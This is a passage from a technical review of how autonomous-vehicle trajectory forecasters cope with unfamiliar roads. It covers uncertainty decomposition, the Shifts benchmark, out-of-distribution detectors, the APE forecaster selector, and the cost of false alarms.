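GoalNet adds at least one path that is not tied to any candidate lane, to cover drivers who leave their lane. During training, a driver counts as following a candidate path if the car stays within 5 m of it. If the driver follows none of them, for example by pulling onto a wide shoulder, the extra path is treated as the correct answer. In one example, this path received a probability of 27% for a car passing another, compared with 2% for a car following its lane. *Map adaptive multimodal trajectory prediction* (2023) similarly combines paths that follow candidate lanes with others that continue the car's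 motion or depend on the wider scene.

GoalNet's extra path usually extends the car's present motion. If a new city's map lacks the lane that a driver is about to take, the forecast can therefore continue straight ahead, as it did on the artificially bent roads. The average results for GoalNet and for Ye and colleagues' method do not show how often this happens, because neither paper reports separate errors for drivers who left their lane on unfamiliar roads.

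## Recognising an unfamiliar scene

Road-relative coordinates and more varied training data reduce the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar roads but do not remove it. A vehicle would be safer if its software could detect an unreliable forecast before the planner acts on it. Detecting one is difficult because a forecast can be uncertain for two reasons.

Suppose a car approaches a T-junction that appears in hundreds of training recordings. The driver isn't signalling, and drivers there turn left and right equally often. The forecaster should give each turn a probability of 0.5, and more recordings wouldn't change that. This uncertainty is called aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the randomness of traffic.

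Now suppose a single car drives along an empty road towards a hairpin bend sharper than any in the training data. The driver has only one sensible option, but the forecast may still be wrong because the model wasn't trained on similar bends. This is epistemic uncertainty, and training on recordings of hairpin bends would reduce it. The planner can leave room for both turns at the T-junction, but leaving room for every predicted path isn't enough at the hairpin, because all of them may be wrong.

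### Disagreement between models

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several forecasters, called an ensemble, on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The models learn to make similar forecasts where training examples are plentiful, but training does not force their forecasts to match where examples are lacking.

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, measure the disagreement with entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. For M models with forecasts $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and an average forecast $\bar{p}$,

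$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The epistemic part I is whatever remains after subtracting the models' average entropy from the total. In an invented example with two models, the total is the same in both scenes, but the parts differ:

| Scene | Model A | Model B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
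|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar T-junction (left / right) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar hairpin (bend / straight on) | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

Real forecasts cover continuous positions, so Distelzweig and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to each model's predicted end points and estimated the entropies from random samples. They tested ensembles of three models on nuScenes. For an ensemble of three different designs, total uncertainty had a correlation of 0.38 with the forecast error, so it accounted for only about 14% of the variation in error. The correlation was 0.36 for the aleatoric part and 0.28 for the epistemic part.

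They then altered the scenes, for example by reversing the car's past track or deleting three quarters of the lanes. For all but one kind of alteration, the median epistemic uncertainty rose above the upper quartile for the original scenes. An alarm set at that median would catch half of the altered scenes and flag fewer than a quarter of the original ones. But the correlation between uncertainty and error mostly fell, so the estimates were less informative about error in the altered scenes, where they were most needed.

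The members of an ensemble can all make the same wrong forecast. They share training data, so they can all learn to continue a car's past motion. Bahari and colleagues tested forecasters with different designs, which often predicted paths off the road on the same artificial bends. Running five models also takes five times as much computation as running one.

### Why a single model can stay confident

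A forecaster already gives each path a probability, but these probabilities only compare the paths with each other. The network typically computes a raw score $z_k$ for each path and converts the scores with

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities a model gives its predicted paths always add up to 1, even if none of the paths fits the road. If every path's score falls by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. An unfamiliar input can even raise the model's confidence. If there are two paths and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one gets a probability of 0.88. If a bend sharper than any in the training data increases the difference to 4, that probability rises to 0.98. Training corrects overconfidence only in situations like those in its examples, so it would not have corrected this case.

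This fits the results in *UniTraj*, where moving MTR from Waymo to Argoverse 2 nearly doubled the final error but raised the probability penalty by less than 0.1.

### The Shifts vehicle dataset

*Shifts* was designed to test whether a model's uncertainty rises when its data become unfamiliar. All 388,406 training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted validation scenes come from Skolkovo, Innopolis and Modiin, and the shifted test scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Shifted scenes can also include rain, sleet or snow. Of the 36,804 test scenes, 9,939 are shifted. Models receive 5 seconds of motion and an HD map, and predict the next 5 seconds.

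The dataset's makers argue that error and uncertainty belong in one score. A model may forecast well in a new city, in which case low uncertainty is correct, or badly in a rare Moscow scene. They therefore imagine an expert who replaces the most uncertain forecasts with the true paths, one after another, and they track the average error that remains. The area under this retention curve (R-AUC) is approximately

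$$\text{R-AUC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\right)$$

where the errors $e_i$ run from the least to the most uncertain case. Suppose four forecasts have errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 m. If the model is least certain about the worst forecast, the R-AUC is 0.88. If it is most certain about that one, the R-AUC is 1.63. A model can therefore improve its score by forecasting better or by ranking its errors better.

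A separate score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), measures how well a forecaster's uncertainty identifies unfamiliar scenes. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar scene gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so random guessing would score 50%.

The baselines use two forecasters, BC and DIM, alone or in ensembles of five. The table gives their average error in metres, with each path weighted by its probability, and the R-AUC for the same error.

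| Baseline | Error, familiar | Error, shifted | R-AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, one model | 1.10 | 1.41 | 0.293 | 52.8% |
| BC, five models | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0.258 | 52.1% |
| DIM, one model | 1.55 | 1.88 | 0.458 | 51.8% |
| DIM, five models | 1.42 | 1.75 | 0.411 | 50.9% |

Errors were 21% to 27% higher on the shifted data, yet detection of unfamiliar scenes was close to chance. The single BC model's uncertainty could still identify many difficult scenes. Ranking its forecasts at random would have given an R-AUC of about 0.58, twice the actual value.

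*Shifts* suggests that aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the unpredictability of traffic itself, is high in all traffic scenes and hides the shift. The baselines' score averages the models' confidence without isolating their disagreement, so this result does not rule out better detection with an ensemble. In the weather-forecasting part of *Shifts*, the best measure of disagreement detected shifted temperature data with an AUROC of 80%, compared with 66% for total uncertainty, although total uncertainty was slightly better at identifying large errors.

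### Newer detectors

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, therefore used separate tools to measure novelty and difficulty. Both tools take as input the 128 numbers that a version of HiVT uses to encode each road user. For novelty, the researchers fitted a mixture of six Gaussians to the training data's encodings and measured how improbable a new encoding is under that mixture. For difficulty, they trained a small network to predict the forecast error. Together the tools add only 0.14 milliseconds per forecast.

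De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, looked for novelty in how strongly a network would have to change to fit a scene. This normally requires the true future, which a vehicle doesn't have. Their method uses the past instead:

1. Split the observed track into two halves and stretch each to the length the model expects.
2. Pass the first half and the map through the forecaster's encoder, which stays unchanged.
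3. Use an extra decoder to predict the second half, and calculate the loss L against what the car really did.
4. Calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to h, the input to the decoder's last layer. The novelty score is its length, $S = \lVert \nabla_h L \rVert$.

A large S means a small change in the network's internal features would change the loss a great deal. The extra decoder doesn't affect the forecasts. The table compares four scores on the *Shifts* test set, all built on the same forecaster.

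| Score | AUROC for shift | R-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the forecast | 50.3% | 0.244 |
| Predicted error | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Improbability of the encoding | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Gradient | 71.0% | – |

A random ranking would have an R-AUC of 0.536 and a perfect one 0.190, so the spread of a single model's forecast is a good guide to error but useless for detecting the shift. The gradient score is clearly better at detection, although it still ranks a familiar scene above a shifted one 29% of the time. The loss alone ranks the two correctly only 51% of the time, so the improvement comes from the gradient.

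De Vita and colleagues also removed certain movements from the Argoverse 1 training data and then tried to detect them. The AUROC was 71% for right turns, 70% for left turns and 79% for fast cars. These results are less reliable because they varied more between training runs and because the unfamiliar cases often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to poor training after removing so many examples. In a vehicle, an alarm that responds to large gradients would miss such cases.

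In a driving simulator, the score one second before impact distinguished episodes that ended in a collision from safe ones, with an AUROC of 96% at both intersections and roundabouts. This tested the detection of imminent danger on roads that were not new.

Another approach waits for the forecasts to fail. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that a forecaster's errors alternate between a low and a high level even in familiar traffic. A single large error is therefore weak evidence of an unfamiliar scene. In a later method, Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, divide the stream of errors into blocks and measure how far the pattern in each block k differs from the training pattern. They call this difference D and accumulate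 it:

$$W_k = \max(0,\ W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta)$$

The system raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. For example, if ζ is 0.3 and b is 0.9, W stays at zero in familiar traffic where D is 0.1. If D rises to 0.5, W grows by 0.2 per block and the alarm comes after five blocks. Doubling b would make false alarms rarer but delay the alarm in this example until the tenth block.

The AUROC was 93% on highway data, 89% on nuScenes and 84% on the dense urban traffic of ApolloScape. When the alarm was set to catch 95% of unfamiliar cases, it also flagged 24%, 31% and 39% of familiar ones, respectively. These figures cannot be compared with those on *Shifts*, because this method uses the forecasts' true errors. The full error of a 3-second forecast is known only 3 seconds later, which may be too late at the first unfamiliar junction.

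### Tests of road layout alone

None of these detectors has been tested on real scenes in which only the road layout is new. *Shifts* combines new cities with new weather, so a detector could be responding to snow, slower traffic or the shape of the junctions. The Argoverse tests withhold movements from training rather than roads. Distelzweig and colleagues deleted lanes from the map, but the road itself stayed the same.

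*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARNOVEL, a simulated benchmark for driving in new situations, including roundabouts and unusual turns. It tests a planner for the vehicle's own path, not forecasts for other road users.

*ControlledShifts* isolates road layout in real data, but Navarro and colleagues used it to measure forecast error, not detection. It would suit a detection test well, because the scenes withheld for their layout overlap with those withheld for danger by only 9%, about what chance would produce. Researchers could therefore check whether an alarm responds to the road or to risky traffic.

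The gradient method might do poorly in such a test because it scores a forecast of the second half of the car's past track. The artificial bends start 5 m ahead of the car and leave that track unchanged, so it could be easy to predict even when the future is not. The map could still affect the score through the encoder.

### Choosing between two forecasters

One way to handle an unreliable forecast is to replace it with a simpler one. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines MTR with a rule that extends the car's motion at constant velocity. A second network, the selector, scores both forecasts and selects the higher-scoring one.

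The selector trains alongside MTR. In each training scene, it learns to give the higher score to whichever forecast was closer to the true path. MTR is often worse than the simple rule early in training and usually better later, so the selector learns from both outcomes. Li and colleagues tested the system, called APE, on transfer from Waymo to Argoverse and from Argoverse to Waymo. The table gives the minFDE in metres.

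| Forecaster | Waymo to Argoverse | Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.84 | 1.53 |
| MTR trained on the other dataset | 12.88 | 9.79 |
| Constant velocity | 8.04 | 16.64 |
| Selection by ensemble disagreement | 9.98 | 14.97 |
| APE | 7.14 | 8.38 |

APE beat both of its components in both directions. Switching to constant velocity whenever three MTR models disagreed gave worse results than APE and, in one direction, much worse results than MTR alone. On familiar data, APE was slightly less accurate than MTR alone because its selector sometimes chose the wrong forecast.

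These gains start from a very weak baseline. MTR's error on Argoverse was 15 times the local model's, whereas in *UniTraj* moving from Waymo to Argoverse 2 less than doubled MTR's error. Li and colleagues state that the input format was the same for both datasets, but a rise this large suggests a problem beyond unfamiliar roads. APE's error was still more than five times the local model's in both directions of transfer.

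In 2026, Zong and colleagues tested APE on two other transfers, and it did far worse than ordinary forecasters. Its minFDE was 9.21 m from Pittsburgh to nuScenes and 8.37 m from Waymo to nuPlan, compared with 3.24 m and 2.13 m for MTR alone. They suggest that the selector did not choose reliably because it did not fully capture the new road conditions, and add that constant velocity is a poor alternative in turns.

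APE's selector apparently chose the single constant-velocity path almost every time. APE's brier-minFDE was identical to its minFDE in both tests, which is possible only if the scored path had a probability of practically 1, and MTR divides its probability among six paths. Always using MTR would have been much better. The selector is itself a trained network, so it can fail on new data just as a forecaster can.

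### Acting on a warning

*Shifts* suggests that a vehicle could respond to high uncertainty by driving more cautiously or asking a remote operator for help. The vehicle could also save the scene for later training.

Filos and colleagues use several models to rate each candidate plan by how likely an expert driver would be to choose it. To be cautious, the planner picks the plan whose lowest rating is highest. If three models rate one plan 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01 and another 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, it chooses the second. On nuScenes, this reduced the error at the end of the planned path by about 9% compared with a single model, from 8.22 m to 7.45 m in Boston and from 8.91 m to 8.09 m in Singapore. Averaging the ratings did almost as well, so most of the gain came from using several models rather than from relying on the lowest rating.

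How readily a vehicle should react depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that the forecast is dangerously wrong, and the response would prevent the harm, reacting is worthwhile when

$$p \cdot C_{\text{missed}} > (1 - p) \cdot C_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for missing a case, 1 for slowing down unnecessarily and 50 for calling an operator unnecessarily. Slowing down is then worthwhile if p, the probability of such a case, is above 0.1%, and calling an operator is worthwhile if p is above 4.8%. Hard braking would have a higher penalty than slowing gently, because the car behind may not stop in time.

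False alarms are a serious problem when unfamiliar cases are rare. In Guo and Su's nuScenes result, the system caught 95% of unfamiliar cases but also flagged 31% of familiar ones. If 1% of cases were unfamiliar, then out of 10,000 cases it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 3,069, so only 3% of its alarms would be right. Even if every unfamiliar case were dangerous, a 3% chance of danger would justify slowing down but not calling an operator. A vehicle that slowed down for almost a third of familiar cases would also be hard to use. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more unfamiliar cases.

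If half of the cases were unfamiliar, as might happen on the first day in a new city, 75% of the alarms would be right. But a vehicle can detect that it is in a new city without a learned detector, by comparing its position with a list of the roads in its training data. Neither that list nor a detector that responds only to novelty can show which new roads will cause large errors.
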